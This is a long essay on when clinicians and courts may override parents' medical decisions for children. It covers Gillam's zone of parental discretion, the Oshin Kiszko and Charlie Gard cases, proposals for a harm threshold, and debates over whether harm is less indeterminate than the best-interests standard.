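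The neonatologist Dominic Wilkinson would decide the same case by prognosis, overriding the parents if the baby had a better than even chance of surviving without profound impairment. He compares two hypothetical babies of the same gestational age. Mary is heavier, and her chance of death or profound impairment is 33 per cent, while Mark's is 71 per cent. Wilkinson would treat Mary whatever her parents wanted and leave the decision about Mark to his parents. His thresholds are easier to apply than Gillam's questions, but they don't include a separate allowance for the harm of overriding parents. In one survey he cites, 94 per cent of Australian neonatologists would have withheld resuscitation at 24 weeks if the parents asked.

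A little algebra shows what the fifth question adds. Let *T* be how well the child would do with the recommended treatment and willing parents, *P* how well the child would do under the parents' choice, and *D* the damage done by overriding them. The parents' choice then costs the child *T* − *P*, and the fifth question allows an override only if:

*T* − *P* > *D*

This is the same as *T* − *D* > *P*. Since *T* − *D* is how well the child would do if clinicians overrode the parents, the fifth question is in effect which of the two real options is better for the child. So the tool combines a harm threshold, in the third question, with a best-interests comparison, in the fifth. Clinicians who can't say which option is best may have the same trouble answering the fifth question.

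### Good enough or harmful

In The Conversation, the Melbourne team contrasts two choices. In the first, parents who want to avoid a blood transfusion for religious reasons ask for a less effective operation that is still very likely to treat their child's condition. The team says doctors should accept this choice. In the second, parents refuse physiotherapy because stretching hurts their child, even though the child won't walk again without it. The team says this choice is outside the zone and doctors should override it.

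Stewart describes a case that is harder to classify. Holly is eleven and has severe cerebral palsy. She chokes on her food and is badly undernourished, but her parents refuse a feeding tube. They fear that she will become too heavy to lift, and they don't want to take away her pleasure in eating. Her hunger and choking suggest significant harm. Yet if her parents can no longer lift her, she may have to leave home, so her weight gain could affect her interests as well as their convenience. Before overriding them, a hospital should find out whether a hoist or a paid carer would solve the lifting problem.

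When parents request treatment, asking whether it harms the child can change the decision. Gillam describes a child with severe brain damage who will never come off a ventilator. The doctors want to withdraw ventilation and the parents object. It is hard to show that dying would be best for the child. But if the child shows no sign of suffering, it is also hard to show that ventilation does harm, so Gillam's group would tend to let it continue. Doctors may still worry that the child is suffering undetected, or will die during a failed resuscitation instead of peacefully with the family.

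A doctor is not always obliged to carry out a request that falls within the zone. Some parents asked a surgeon to amputate their child's leg, which he might have saved, because they thought a prosthesis would be better than repeated reconstruction. Gillam thought their request looked acceptable under the tool, but granting it would have required the surgeon to do something he believed was wrong. She treats his integrity as a further consideration. She also thinks fair allocation takes priority over even the child's best interests when intensive care beds are truly scarce.

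### Oshin Kiszko

Doctors in Perth, Western Australia, diagnosed five-year-old Oshin Kiszko with a brain tumour in December 2015. After surgery, they recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which his parents refused. The Family Court of Western Australia ruled on his treatment three times in 2016. The judges applied the best-interests standard, but the facts are detailed enough to test Gillam's questions on them.

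In March, the parents wanted only alternative therapy. *Courts Overrule Parent's Decision* (Bird, 2016) reports that the combined treatment gave Oshin a 50 to 60 per cent chance of surviving five years, and the court found that he would die without treatment. Losing that chance is a significant harm, and the distress an override would cause Oshin and his parents probably would not outweigh it. The five questions therefore favour an override, and the court ordered chemotherapy.

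The baby born at 24 weeks had roughly the same chance, yet Gillam would not have overridden his parents. A clinician who treats the two cases differently needs a reason, and one possibility is that a five-year-old, unlike a newborn, already has friends and plans to lose. But that reason depends on a view about what makes death bad, which the five questions don't settle.

By May the dispute was about radiotherapy. The treating team thought Oshin had no realistic chance without it. An independent oncologist thought chemotherapy alone was also acceptable, because radiation can impair a young child's thinking. A clinician who agreed with the oncologist would answer no to the third question and leave the decision to the parents. *Court Weighs up Quality vs Length of Child's Life* (2016) records that the judge saw two ethical questions: whether life or its quality should get more emphasis, and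 whether he or the parents should decide that. He refused to order radiotherapy. SBS's *WA boy won't be forced into radiotherapy* adds that the parents had undertaken to continue chemotherapy.

Oshin responded well, but his parents then chose palliative care, and the hospital went back to court. According to PM Lawyers' *Palliative care in best interests of the child* (2016), delay had reduced his prospects, and the evidence now put his chance of a cure at 30 to 40 per cent. The risks of treatment included stroke and loss of sight, hearing and intellect. The hospital's ethics committee was divided.

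The fourth question was now much more important. HWL Ebsworth's *Parents finally "win" palliative care for child in Western Australia* (2016) reports that the litigation had exhausted the parents and left them less able to care for their son. During one procedure, his mother refused to comfort him, in protest, and filmed him instead. Justice O'Brien gave significant independent weight to this effect on their care, and ruled for palliative care.

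Two careful clinicians could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the September decision. Suppose, using invented scores, that both rate palliative care at 0 and a cure at 80, allowing for likely disabilities. A 35 per cent chance of a cure is worth 28, and the burdens of treatment reduce this to 20. Both consider losing those 20 points a significant harm. One thinks Oshin's parents would comfort him once the court had ruled, and puts the damage from overriding them at 10, so she would seek an order. Her colleague expects months of treatment without their support, puts the damage at 25, and would not seek one. O'Brien likewise thought that "different people of equal compassion, sincerity and integrity" could reach very different conclusions.

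Gillam's "sure enough" test supports the colleague's view, because it leaves the decision with the parents when clinicians are in real doubt. By that test, palliative care was barely within the zone by September. None of the doctors who gave evidence had stopped curative treatment for a child who was responding to it.

Under the fourth question, parents can also benefit from making an override more damaging. Oshin's parents admitted helping to cause the delay that reduced his chances, and O'Brien declined to consider their role. *Parents' Opposition to Potentially Life-saving Treatment for Minors* (2016) calls the rulings "a problematic precedent". Ignoring the damage would not help a child who will suffer it anyway, but hospitals can try to reduce it, for instance by having a relative or nurse the child trusts present during treatment.

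### Winters's checklist

Winters (2018), in *When Parents Refuse*, thought that uncertain and complex refusals needed more concrete steps. With her three-part tool, clinicians first identify the nature of the disagreement, then go through checklists of the main elements of the harm principle and the zone of parental discretion, and finally use a "think list" of specific questions about the case.

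Identifying what the disagreement was about could have helped in Perth. The dispute in May was partly about whether chemotherapy alone offered a realistic chance, which further medical advice might have settled. The judge's question about life and its quality concerned values, and more medical evidence would not have resolved it. A checklist can keep a tired team from forgetting the harm of overriding the parents, but it can't determine how great that harm is.

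In *Best Interest, Harm, God's Will, Parental Discretion, or Utility*, Lantos (2018) doubts that any framework can settle the hardest cases, because each has grey areas. He wants doctors and parents to use every available theory and to keep talking. In three of five published cases he describes, parents who had demanded treatment eventually agreed to limit it. That supports patience when a child can safely wait, but Oshin's chances fell during the delay.

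### Criticism and the authors' reply

Pickering (2016), in *Where angels fear to tread*, points out that health professionals or ethics committees effectively decide where the zone ends, though parents may have their own view of what counts as harm. He also worries that requiring *probable* harm lets parents take small risks of very serious harm, for example by refusing a vaccine. Gillam could accept this as a drawback of having a threshold, since a rule against every small risk would leave parents little discretion.

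Alderson (2017), in *Children's consent and the zone of parental discretion*, objects that the 2016 book largely ignores what children want. Its 26 hard cases involve patients from birth to age 17, including a 14-year-old with advanced cancer facing chemotherapy with little hope of success, and a 15-year-old whose mother requested cosmetic genital surgery for her. Alderson has interviewed many children about their treatment, and argues that some understand it well at a surprisingly young age. She also thinks that ethicists who rely on clinicians' accounts tend to share clinicians' biases. Nurses and other staff can ask Gillam's service for advice, but families cannot.

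In *The zone of parental discretion and the complexity of paediatrics*, McDougall, Gillam and colleagues (2018) reply that they were addressing the narrower problem of what a clinician should do in an entrenched disagreement with parents. They see children's role in decisions as a broader subject, and their tool as compatible with valuing children's rights. This is a fair defence of the tool but a weaker defence of how the book uses it. Clinicians must consider a 14-year-old's dread of more chemotherapy under the second question and the harm of forcing treatment on her under the fourth, so they can't answer either question properly without asking her.

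Alderson also argues that the tool conceals best interests inside the word "harm", which makes it hard to see how the tool could be clearer than the best-interests standard. The algebra partly supports her. But the third question still stops clinicians from overriding parents over small losses, even when an override would leave the child slightly better off.

### Use since 2016

The University of Melbourne reports that clinicians and teachers use the tool in Australia and abroad. Ethicists have applied it to new kinds of case. *Hearing Parents' Voices*, for example, applies it to parents' refusal of cochlear implants. In newborn intensive care, a genetic test can change the limits of the zone. *Managing the Uncertainty of "Precision" While Navigating Goals of Care*, from December 2025, explains that a diagnosis with a poor outlook may make palliative care a reasonable choice for a very sick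 baby, while one with a good outlook may make intensive care obligatory.

*What's in It for the Kid?*, a 2026 paper on children with disabilities, raises the problem of repeated second-best choices. Suppose the threshold for significant harm is a loss of 10 points. If parents make ten choices that each set their child back 4 points, no single choice crosses the threshold, but the child may lose 40 points altogether. Clinicians would need to review the whole pattern of care as well as the latest refusal.

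Hospital staff can disagree about the limits of the zone. *Moral Distress in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* warns that parents may get more or less latitude depending on how clinicians apply it. A doctor may accept the parents' wishes because following them would not amount to medical neglect, while the nurse who carries them out believes she is hurting the child.

Alderson noted in 2017 that the tool came with no evidence of better outcomes for families. The Melbourne cases can't provide that evidence by themselves, because the team built the tool from them. A fairer test would be to give the same new cases to several hospital teams, some using the five questions and some using the best-interests standard, and compare how often the teams in each group agreed.

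## The Charlie Gard case and the proposal for a medical harm threshold, 2017 onwards

English courts, like the court in Perth, settle disputes over a child's treatment by asking what is best for the child. They don't first ask whether the parents' choice would do significant harm, as they must under section 31 before making a care order. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby, argued that courts should ask this first in treatment disputes too. The parents lost in every court, but campaigners then took the idea to Parliament.

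### What the parents and the hospital wanted

Charlie, born in August 2016, had a rare genetic disease that starved his brain and muscles of energy. By early 2017 he depended on a ventilator at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London and could no longer move his arms or legs, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017). His parents wanted to try nucleoside therapy, which seemed to have helped some patients with a less severe disease caused by a different mutation. Nobody had tried it on a human, or even a mouse, with Charlie's mutation. An American neurologist was willing to give it to him, and Solicitors Journal's *Appeal judges uphold decision to withdraw life-support for Charlie Gard* reports that the parents raised £1.3 million to pay for it.

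The hospital had itself planned to give Charlie the therapy and had begun preparing an application to an ethics committee. Then he started having seizures, and his doctors concluded that treatment would only prolong his suffering. They asked the High Court (2017) to declare that they could lawfully withdraw ventilation and provide palliative care. Their request relied on the court's inherent jurisdiction, a power to protect children that doesn't depend on a statute.

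Mr Justice Francis granted it in April 2017. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH response to Charlie Gard Court of Appeal ruling today* (2017) quotes him as putting the chance of any benefit "as close to zero as makes no difference". According to the UK Supreme Court's later summary (2017), he also found that Charlie's brain damage was almost entirely irreversible and that Charlie was probably in more than slight pain, though nobody could be certain.

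The parents disputed how badly damaged Charlie's brain was, but they accepted that his current life was not worth sustaining without hope of improvement, so the main disagreement was about whether there was any hope. Once the judge had found that there was practically none, the answer under the best-interests standard was clear, even by the parents' own values. The case is therefore a poor example of indeterminacy, although critics of the standard often start from it.

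### The argument from the Ashya King case

On appeal, the parents' new lawyers made a new argument, which Auckland and Goold describe in *Defining the Limits of Parental Authority*. The lawyers divided treatment disputes into two categories. In the first, parents oppose the doctors' plan but have no viable alternative, and the court decides what is best for the child. In the second, the parents have a viable alternative, and the lawyers argued that a court could then overrule them only if their choice was likely to cause the child significant harm.

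Charlie Gard's parents relied on *Re King*, a 2014 High Court case about Ashya King, a five-year-old with a brain tumour. Ashya's parents wanted him to have proton therapy in Prague instead of conventional radiotherapy in England, and Mr Justice Baker allowed it. He wrote that the state "has no business interfering" with parents unless their child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of inadequate care.

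The Court of Appeal dismissed the parents' appeal in May 2017. Francis had found that nucleoside therapy would do Charlie no good, so it was not a viable alternative, and the case would not have belonged in the second category even if that category existed. Lord Justice McFarlane also rejected the argument as a matter of law. He said the judge in *King* had applied the best-interests standard and let the parents decide because "there really was nothing to choose" between the two forms of radiotherapy.

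The parents' lawyers had also pointed to the threshold for care orders. Rachel Taylor, a legal scholar cited in Wilkinson's *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making* (2019), thinks the law can consistently treat care orders and treatment rulings differently. A care order gives a council continuing power over a child's life, while a treatment ruling settles one question. This distinction is sensible for most treatments but less persuasive when the question is whether the child will be kept alive.

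English judges have described the parents' role under the best-interests standard in two ways that are not fully consistent. In *An NHS Trust v. MB* (2006), the judge treated parents' views as evidence, often valuable because parents know their child well, but called the parents' own wishes "wholly irrelevant" except for what those wishes reveal about their relationship with the child. McFarlane quoted an earlier judge who thought a child's best interests include an expectation that parents will make the hardest decisions.

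If that expectation has a value of its own, *e* points, a court should overrule the parents only when another option is better for the child by more than *e*. This margin is a threshold, though perhaps a very low one. If *e* is zero, parents who disagree with the doctors can win only by showing that their choice is at least as good.

### Why the threshold would not have saved the parents' case

The Court of Appeal added that Francis would have found significant harm if anyone had asked him to consider it. The therapy was a powder to mix into Charlie's feed, and at worst it might have upset his bowels. But he would have had to stay on a ventilator while he received it, and the doctors agreed that this would probably expose him to continued pain and distress.

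McFarlane's reasoning about harm relied partly on the best-interests standard, which the parents wanted to displace. He said there was a prospect of significant harm because the therapy would bring no benefit and Charlie would have to stay on life support, which Francis had already found was not in his best interests. The evidence of pain provides a separate reason to find harm, but Francis had treated the pain as likely, not certain. The parents later complained that the appeal judges had decided the question of harm without hearing witnesses on it.

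Even if a child in Charlie's position were unconscious and definitely felt nothing, Wilkinson thinks keeping the child alive could count as uncertain benefit, no benefit, uncertain harm or serious harm, depending on how one values such a life. A judge applying a harm threshold would have to choose among these before knowing whether the court could intervene.

In June the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. It held that the parents had no arguable case for any test other than best interests, and agreed that Charlie would probably suffer significant harm if his life were prolonged. It postponed the withdrawal of ventilation for three weeks so that the parents could apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges hesitated to do this because they felt that they would be "complicit" in acting against his interests.

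The parents told the European Court of Human Rights that overruling them without a risk of significant harm violated their right to family life. The judges declared the application inadmissible by a majority, and Charlie died in July. The judges noted a broad international consensus that children's best interests must be paramount, but said their earlier cases gave little guidance on such unusual facts. They didn't need to choose between the standards, since the British courts had found a risk of significant harm. Their decision therefore leaves open whether the European Convention could require a harm threshold for medical treatment.

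English law has not changed on this point. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2018 in the case of Alfie Evans, another critically ill child. In an appeal about a boy, Archie Battersbee, the Court of Appeal (2022) repeated that the individual child's best interests, "in the widest sense", are the paramount consideration.

### Threshold first, best interests second

In a 2019 article, *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms*, the legal academics Auckland and Goold propose changing the law so that a court would first ask whether the parents' choice risks significant harm to the child. The parents would decide unless it does, in which case the court would choose whatever is best for the child. Clinicians apply the same two tests in the same order when they answer Gillam's third and fifth questions.

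Supporters of a harm threshold argue partly that reasonable people hold different values. They also cite the worldwide attention Charlie received as evidence of a gap between the law and what many people think it should be. *How should we decide how to treat the child* replies that a widely held view may still be wrong. Publicity is also weak evidence, because many people following the story may not have known how unlikely the therapy was to work.

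Wilkinson gives a fuller defence of a harm threshold. Like Mnookin, he thinks people would disagree about what is best even with perfect forecasts, so a court shouldn't claim to know the single best answer. He also thinks parents need freedom to make ethical choices about how to raise their children, partly because they have to live with the results more than anyone except the child. And he thinks a harm threshold would fit what doctors already do. Doctors don't usually start child protection proceedings when parents refuse a routine vaccine or ask for a harmless complementary medicine with no scientific basis, even though neither choice is best for the child.

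None of this would have changed the result for Ashya or Charlie. The two standards would differ in the hypothetical case of a boy with a deformed hip. A short, safe operation would give him a 90 per cent chance of walking normally. His parents prefer a brace that would give him a 60 per cent chance, and a reputable clinic abroad is willing to fit it. If either treatment failed, he would have a slight limp.

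| Standard | Ashya King | Charlie Gard | The boy with the hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Parents decide, since the treatments are about equally good | Ventilation stops | Court orders the operation |
| Harm threshold first | Parents decide, since neither treatment does significant harm | Ventilation stops, since continuing it probably does significant harm | Parents decide, if a higher risk of a slight limp is not significant harm |

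Opponents of the reform worry about cases like the hip case, where everyone agrees on the odds and the operation is clearly better, but the court can't order it. Wilkinson's argument from moral uncertainty doesn't help the parents, because hardly anyone thinks the brace is as good as the operation. They would have to appeal to parental freedom and to the damage that a court fight and a forced operation might do.

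A two-stage test also treats similar children differently. Suppose a loss of 10 points, measured against the best available treatment, counts as significant harm. If parents choose an option 9 points worse than the best one, their child loses 9 points. If they choose one 11 points worse, the court orders the best treatment, so the child loses nothing apart from the harm of the dispute. Lowering the threshold would limit the loss, but courts would overrule more parents.

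### Does a harm threshold favour parents?

*How should we decide how to treat the child* identifies a missing step in the case for reform. The threshold doesn't determine who should choose between two treatments if neither is significantly harmful. Parents get to choose only because the reformers also presume that parents should normally decide. Someone who presumed that doctors should decide could adopt the same threshold and let the hospital operate on the boy's hip.

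The reformers therefore need a separate argument for parental authority. The article correctly denies that a right to run one's own life can justify this authority, because a parent's decision about treatment is a choice about someone else's life. But Wilkinson also relies on the overlap between parents' and children's interests, and on the idea that making ethical choices for children is a necessary part of being a parent. These are reasons to give parents some latitude without treating the child as an extension of them. It is harder to say how much latitude they justify, but a parent who has misunderstood the odds has a weaker claim to it than one who understands them and values something else.

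The article also argues that a harm threshold would conflict with doctors' duties under criminal and tort law. English courts already refuse to make doctors give treatment against their professional judgement. A ruling for Charlie's parents could have let them take him to America, but it would not have required Great Ormond Street to provide the therapy.

Wilkinson proposes a compromise that fits this limit, the *conditional harm threshold*. It would apply only when a court is asked to stop parents from pursuing treatment that other health professionals are offering. It would have protected Ashya's parents, and Charlie's parents could have invoked it because the American neurologist had offered to treat him. If no other doctor would treat a child, the court would still apply the best-interests standard.

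A drawback is that a family's rights would then depend on finding a willing doctor, which is easier with money or publicity. An expert at Charlie's trial said that doctors in the United States "will try anything" if there is funding. She may have exaggerated, but a court would at least need to check that the offer was medically serious.

### Charlie's Law and the official review

Charlie's parents set up the Charlie Gard Foundation, which campaigned for what it called Charlie's Law. The proposals included replacing the best-interests standard with a significant harm test and offering mediation when parents and doctors disagree. In 2021 the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous introduced the Children (Access to Treatment) Bill as a private member's bill, but it did not become law.

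Baroness Finlay then proposed an amendment to the government's Health and Care Bill. It would have prevented courts from obstructing parents who sought "disease-modifying treatment" for their child, in Britain or abroad. A court could still have intervened if the medical institution was not generally regarded as responsible and reliable, or if the parents' plan posed "a disproportionate risk of significant harm".

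The word "disproportionate" makes the amendment different from a simple harm threshold. A risk is presumably disproportionate relative to the treatment's possible benefit, so the judge would have to weigh the two. The amendment would probably not have helped Charlie's parents. *Treatment withdrawal* (Lawson, 2017) described the American centre as reputable, so the institution probably would not have been an obstacle. But the prospect of benefit was close to zero, so almost any real risk of suffering would have been disproportionate.

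Parliament rejected the amendment, but section 177 of the Health and Care Act 2022 required the government to arrange a review of the causes of disputes over critically ill children. The health department commissioned the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, to carry it out. The Council's 2023 report, *Disagreements in the Care of Critically Ill Children*, acknowledged "considerable debate" about a significant harm test but found no compelling reason to adopt one, which was a setback for the reformers. *How should we decide how to treat the child* welcomes the conclusion but calls the Council's discussion of the arguments brief.

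The High Court continued to apply the best-interests standard that year in the case of Indi Gregory, a baby with profound and incurable disorders. It held that the pain of the invasive treatments her parents wanted outweighed the benefits.

In August 2023, the government removed the means test for parents' legal aid in cases where a hospital applies to withdraw or withhold a child's life-sustaining treatment. Charlie's parents had at first depended on lawyers who worked for free. Legal aid doesn't change the legal standard, but it gives parents a better chance to test a hospital's evidence, which in Charlie's case mattered more than the choice between best interests and harm.

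## Whether harm is less indeterminate than best interests, 2016 to 2026

One argument for a change like Charlie's Law is that the best-interests standard often gives no definite answer, but this supports the change only if a harm threshold gives one more often. In *Harm is all you need?*, Giles Birchley denies that it does. He argues that English courts applying a harm threshold have decided similar cases differently, and that switching from "best interests" to "harm" only renames the problem.

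### Four couples and their babies

Birchley's main evidence is a series of four English cases from 2004 to 2014. In each, a childless couple of African origin living in Britain had gone to a clinic in Africa after conventional fertility treatment failed. The woman came to believe she was pregnant, went through what seemed to be labour at the clinic, and was given a baby. DNA tests showed that none of the women was the mother of the child she brought home, though each was convinced that she was. The couples' care of the babies was thought to be exemplary.

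In the 2004 case, Mr Justice Ryder accepted that the woman was the victim of a cruel deception. But he found the boy at risk of harm because the boy would grow up believing his birth was a miracle, might be devastated to learn the truth, and would have no family medical history. The court removed the boy permanently. In 2012 another judge also thought a couple had been deceived, and the press reported that they kept the baby. In 2014 a third judge held that a child had been harmed, but not by the couple, who also kept the child. The outcome of the remaining case is not public.

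These cases show that judges can disagree when applying the harm threshold to similar facts. But the 2014 decision depended on who had caused the harm, which section 31 treats as a separate question, so it is not evidence that the word "harm" is itself indeterminate. Four cases are also too few to establish Birchley's further claim that the two standards are about equally indeterminate.

Birchley also thinks judges avoid the word "harm" when they sympathise with parents. In recent English judgments, for example, judges don't describe a religious refusal of life-saving blood products as harm. If a finding of harm depends partly on sympathy, the threshold is less predictable than it looks. But judges usually decide those cases under the inherent jurisdiction, which doesn't require a finding of harm, so the absence of the word is weak evidence that they are avoiding it. Saunders (2020), in *A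 sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, adds that parents are likely to resent interference whatever a court calls it.

Other critics object to the concept itself. Bester (2018) argues in *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard* that adopting the harm principle creates serious conceptual problems of its own. Saunders quotes him as saying that worries about indeterminacy and imposing values are "just as applicable" to the harm principle. *How should we decide how to treat the child* gives a possible reason. If harm is a setback to someone's interests, as Feinberg held, then people who disagree about a child's interests will also disagree about what harms her.

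### Four sources of doubt

People who agree that courts should intervene only to prevent serious harm can still disagree about how bad an outcome is, how likely it is, what to compare it with, and how much harm counts as serious.

How bad an outcome is depends on which of the child's interests count. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* (Neefjes, 2023) compares England and Wales with the Netherlands and Germany, which have both used harm thresholds for more than a century. Dutch courts may consider only the child's health, while German courts may consider physical, mental and spiritual well-being. A German court let deaf parents refuse a cochlear implant for their youngest child, partly because the child would have had to spend many hours away from the family learning spoken language. Neefjes thinks a Dutch court might well have authorised the implant.

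Opinions differ most about life support. Birchley notes that withdrawing it might be a catastrophic harm or no harm at all. It can also be hard to say whether continuing it does harm. When a hospital wanted to stop treating Pippa Knight, a girl in a persistent vegetative state, her mother's lawyers argued that treatment couldn't harm a child who was unable to suffer. The judge still counted the daily medical procedures as burdens. He was applying the best-interests standard, but a harm threshold would also have required him to decide whether treatment could harm her.

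Estimating how likely a harm is requires a forecast. In the 2004 baby case, Ryder had to consider how a small boy might react, perhaps many years later, to learning where he came from. A harm threshold avoids long forecasts only if it is limited to imminent harm. Diekema's threshold has this limit, but section 31 does not.

People often don't state the comparison behind a claim of harm. Saunders imagines parents whose move for work forces their daughter to change schools and leave her friends. She may be significantly worse off than she was before the move, and worse off than if the family had stayed. She is harmed on either baseline, but hardly anyone would stop the move if she still had a good life. Conversely, parents who neglect a child may leave her no worse off than before. To call this harm, one has to compare her life with what her parents owed her, which requires a view about parents'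 duties.

The baseline could also have mattered in Charlie Gard's case. Neefjes asks whether a court should consider the side effects of nucleoside therapy alone or add them to the burdens of the ventilator he was already on. Added together, they might cross the threshold, while the mild side effects alone probably would not. (Researchers who try to define harm formally for machines have to choose a baseline too.)

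A harm threshold may give no guidance when every option is dangerous. *As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)*, a 2023 article about children who depend on medical technology, describes Gracie, a girl who could not live without a ventilator and even with it had sudden periods of dangerously low oxygen. Every available option seemed to carry a significant risk of serious harm, so a rule against such options would have forbidden all of them. Diekema's version avoids this by comparing the parents' choice with the alternatives, but someone still has to make that comparison.

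Finally, the word "significant" does not specify how much harm meets the threshold. *How should we decide how to treat the child* points out that "best" at least has a natural stopping point, because no option can be better than the best one. A legislature also cannot specify an amount of harm the way it can specify an age, because there is no accepted scale for measuring harm.

People also disagree about whether the same choice can be permissible or impermissible depending on the parents' reasons. Bioethics Today reports Moore and Caruso Brown's view that it can. In one English case, doctors thought dialysis and palliative care were evenly balanced for a child with kidney failure, but the parents refused the surgery needed to continue dialysis because they relied on prayer. If only harm counts, the parents should probably decide. Neefjes thinks the answer is open under section 31, which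 also refers to what a reasonable parent would do.

Doctors' opinions may settle some of this doubt in practice. Neefjes found eight reported care-order cases that involved a dispute over medical treatment, and in all of them the judge accepted the medical evidence and held that the threshold was crossed. In one, the parents wanted to tube-feed their child blended ordinary food. The judge chose commercial feeds because the treating doctor preferred them, although there was no evidence that a blended diet was worse. Deferring to doctors makes the result predictable, but it is unlikely to satisfy people who want a harm threshold to give parents more freedom.

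### Fewer considerations, but not always fewer doubts

Saunders thinks indeterminacy can't be a reason to prefer the best-interests standard to a harm threshold. Applying a harm threshold requires judging only harms, while applying the best-interests standard requires judging both harms and benefits. Any uncertainty about harms therefore affects both standards, and the best-interests standard adds uncertainty about benefits. This further uncertainty may be large, because people agree more readily that pain and degradation are bad than about what makes a life good. The philosopher John Finnis, for example, reduced all goods to seven basic ones, including knowledge, play and religion, but he didn't rank them. A child can also pursue a single good, such as knowledge, in different ways, including science or detective stories.

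This argument shows that best interests involves at least as many disputed considerations as the harm threshold, but not that it leaves more cases undecided. A person can know that one option is worse than another without knowing whether it is seriously worse. For the boy with the deformed hip, the operation was clearly better than the brace, but it was open to dispute whether choosing the brace did significant harm.

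Wilkinson and Nair (2016), in *Harm isn't all you need*, defend the threshold differently, by separating what parents ought to do from what the law should permit. They note that every choice bad enough to cross the harm threshold also fails the best-interests test, but not the reverse. (Gracie's case is an exception if a risk counts as harm even when no option avoids it.) A harm threshold therefore lets outsiders override fewer choices, though it can still be unclear which ones.

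Wilkinson makes a similar concession. *How should we decide how to treat the child* quotes him as saying that the harm threshold may be vague, though no vaguer than best interests, and that several arguments for it don't depend on its being clear. A reformer who takes this position can accept much of Birchley's evidence, but can't argue for the threshold on the grounds that it offers greater certainty.

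### A third home

The two homes from Mnookin's problem show where a threshold removes doubt and where it doesn't. As before, *w* is the weight on warmth. Suppose a child already lives in one of the homes and the state may intervene only if that home's total score is below 4. The table adds a third home, which is cold but gets excellent results.

| | Warmth | Achievement | Total | Lowest possible total |
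|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 8 | 5 | 5 + 3*w* | 5 |
| Home B | 6 | 8 | 8 − 2*w* | 6 |
| Home C | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6*w* | 2 |

Homes A and B both pass, whatever weight *w* a judge gives to warmth. The judges who set *w* at 0.7 and 0.5 disagreed about which home was better, but they now agree that the state should leave a child in either one.

Home C falls below the line only if:

8 − 6*w* < 4

This means *w* must be more than two thirds. The first judge scores Home C at 3.8 and would intervene, while the second scores it at 5 and would not. Both have applied the rule correctly, so the threshold is indeterminate here in the same sense as best interests.

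The best-interests standard gives a clearer answer if the court has to choose between Homes B and C. They are equal on achievement and B is warmer, so B scores 4*w* higher, and any judge who gives warmth any weight would choose it. Which standard leaves more doubt therefore depends on the case.

It also depends on how many homes are close to the line. Suppose that homes are spread evenly over every combination of scores from 0 to 10, and that the same two judges assess them:

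| Question | How often the judges disagree |
|---|---|
| Which of two random homes is better? | About 12 per cent of pairs |
| Does a random home score below 4? | About 13 per cent of homes |
| Does a random home score below 2? | About 4 per cent of homes |

On these assumptions, a threshold of 4 produces slightly more disagreement than asking which home is better. A threshold of 2 produces much less, but it protects fewer children. The judge who weights warmth and achievement equally would find 32 per cent of homes below 4 and 8 per cent below 2, so lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 would leave children in the 24 per cent of homes that fall between.

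Real homes aren't spread evenly, and most are probably well above any line a legislature would choose. A home that scores at least 4 on both counts passes at every weight. A threshold would therefore settle the great majority of ordinary cases, including many where nobody could say which option was best. Most of the doubt would concern families near the line, and some of those, like Amelia's, end up in court.

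### Harm or "good enough"

The line at 4 measures how well a child is doing, not how much worse off someone has made her. This makes it closer to Saunders's own proposal, a *sufficiency threshold*, under which outsiders may intervene only when parents' decisions fall below an adequate standard. Saunders points out that most of the authors Diekema quotes in support of a harm threshold write about what is minimal, tolerable or adequate, and don't mention harm.

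The case of the family that moves for work is easier under a sufficiency threshold. If the daughter's score falls from 8 to 6, she is still well above the threshold of 4, so the court needn't ask whether the move harmed her. A child whose score stays at 3 is below the threshold even if her parents never made her worse off.

Saunders rejects defining "harm" as whatever justifies intervention, because the definition is circular. If a choice counts as harmful only because the state may override it, the harm can't also explain why the state may do so. Lady Hale made much the same objection in Amelia's case.

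Saunders doesn't claim that his threshold is more determinate than Diekema's. He leaves open whether "good enough" means the same for every child or depends on each child's best available option. A very sick child such as Gracie might score below 4 under every possible plan, so nothing her parents chose would meet a fixed threshold. A threshold relative to her best option would avoid that problem, but a court would first have to work out what that option was.

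### Agreement in clear cases

A change of standard might matter less than this argument suggests. Neefjes searched for reported cases from 1990 to July 2022 in which parents refused treatment, and found 25 from England and Wales, 13 from the Netherlands and 10 from Germany. Courts authorised treatment meant to save a child's life in 30 of 32 disputes, and other treatment in 12 of 14. She concludes that introducing a harm threshold in England would leave most outcomes unchanged.

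Both exceptions in the second group came from courts using a harm threshold. One was the German cochlear implant case. In the other, a Dutch court declined to order a kidney transplant for a child who was stable on dialysis, because the main benefit was to prevent heart disease in adulthood and the child could decide later. Neefjes thinks the best-interests standard would probably have led to a transplant in childhood.

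This evidence suggests that the standards agree when the danger is severe, as it was in most of the cases. It is less informative about disputes over moderate harm, because doctors may settle those without going to court. Neefjes expects a threshold to matter most for children who can no longer suffer. If a court had to find significant harm before it could hear a case, some of these children might stay on life support that their doctors considered futile.

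American paediatric ethicists have also found that they agree more than their articles suggested. In *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making*, Diekema and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the conflict between intervention principles is superficial, because the principles sometimes lead to the same advice and sometimes address different problems or assume different background conditions. The article builds on consensus recommendations by Salter, Hester and colleagues (2023), which Bester, one of the harm principle's main critics, co-wrote.

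*Telling is Caring* (2026) summarises recommendations that clinicians seek state intervention only when they have exhausted less restrictive options and the parents' decision either puts the child at significant risk of serious and imminent harm or fails to meet her basic interests. This combines Diekema's test with one much like Ross's. People who disagree about which test is right can therefore endorse the same rule, but it doesn't specify which interests are basic or which risks are significant.

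The group's agreement is real, but it is strongest on the least disputed cases. Its clear case is a six-year-old with leukaemia who has a 90 per cent chance of surviving five years with chemotherapy. Almost any standard would allow doctors to seek treatment over her parents' objections. The recommendations also cover only young children, excluding newborns and adolescents, whose cases are often harder.

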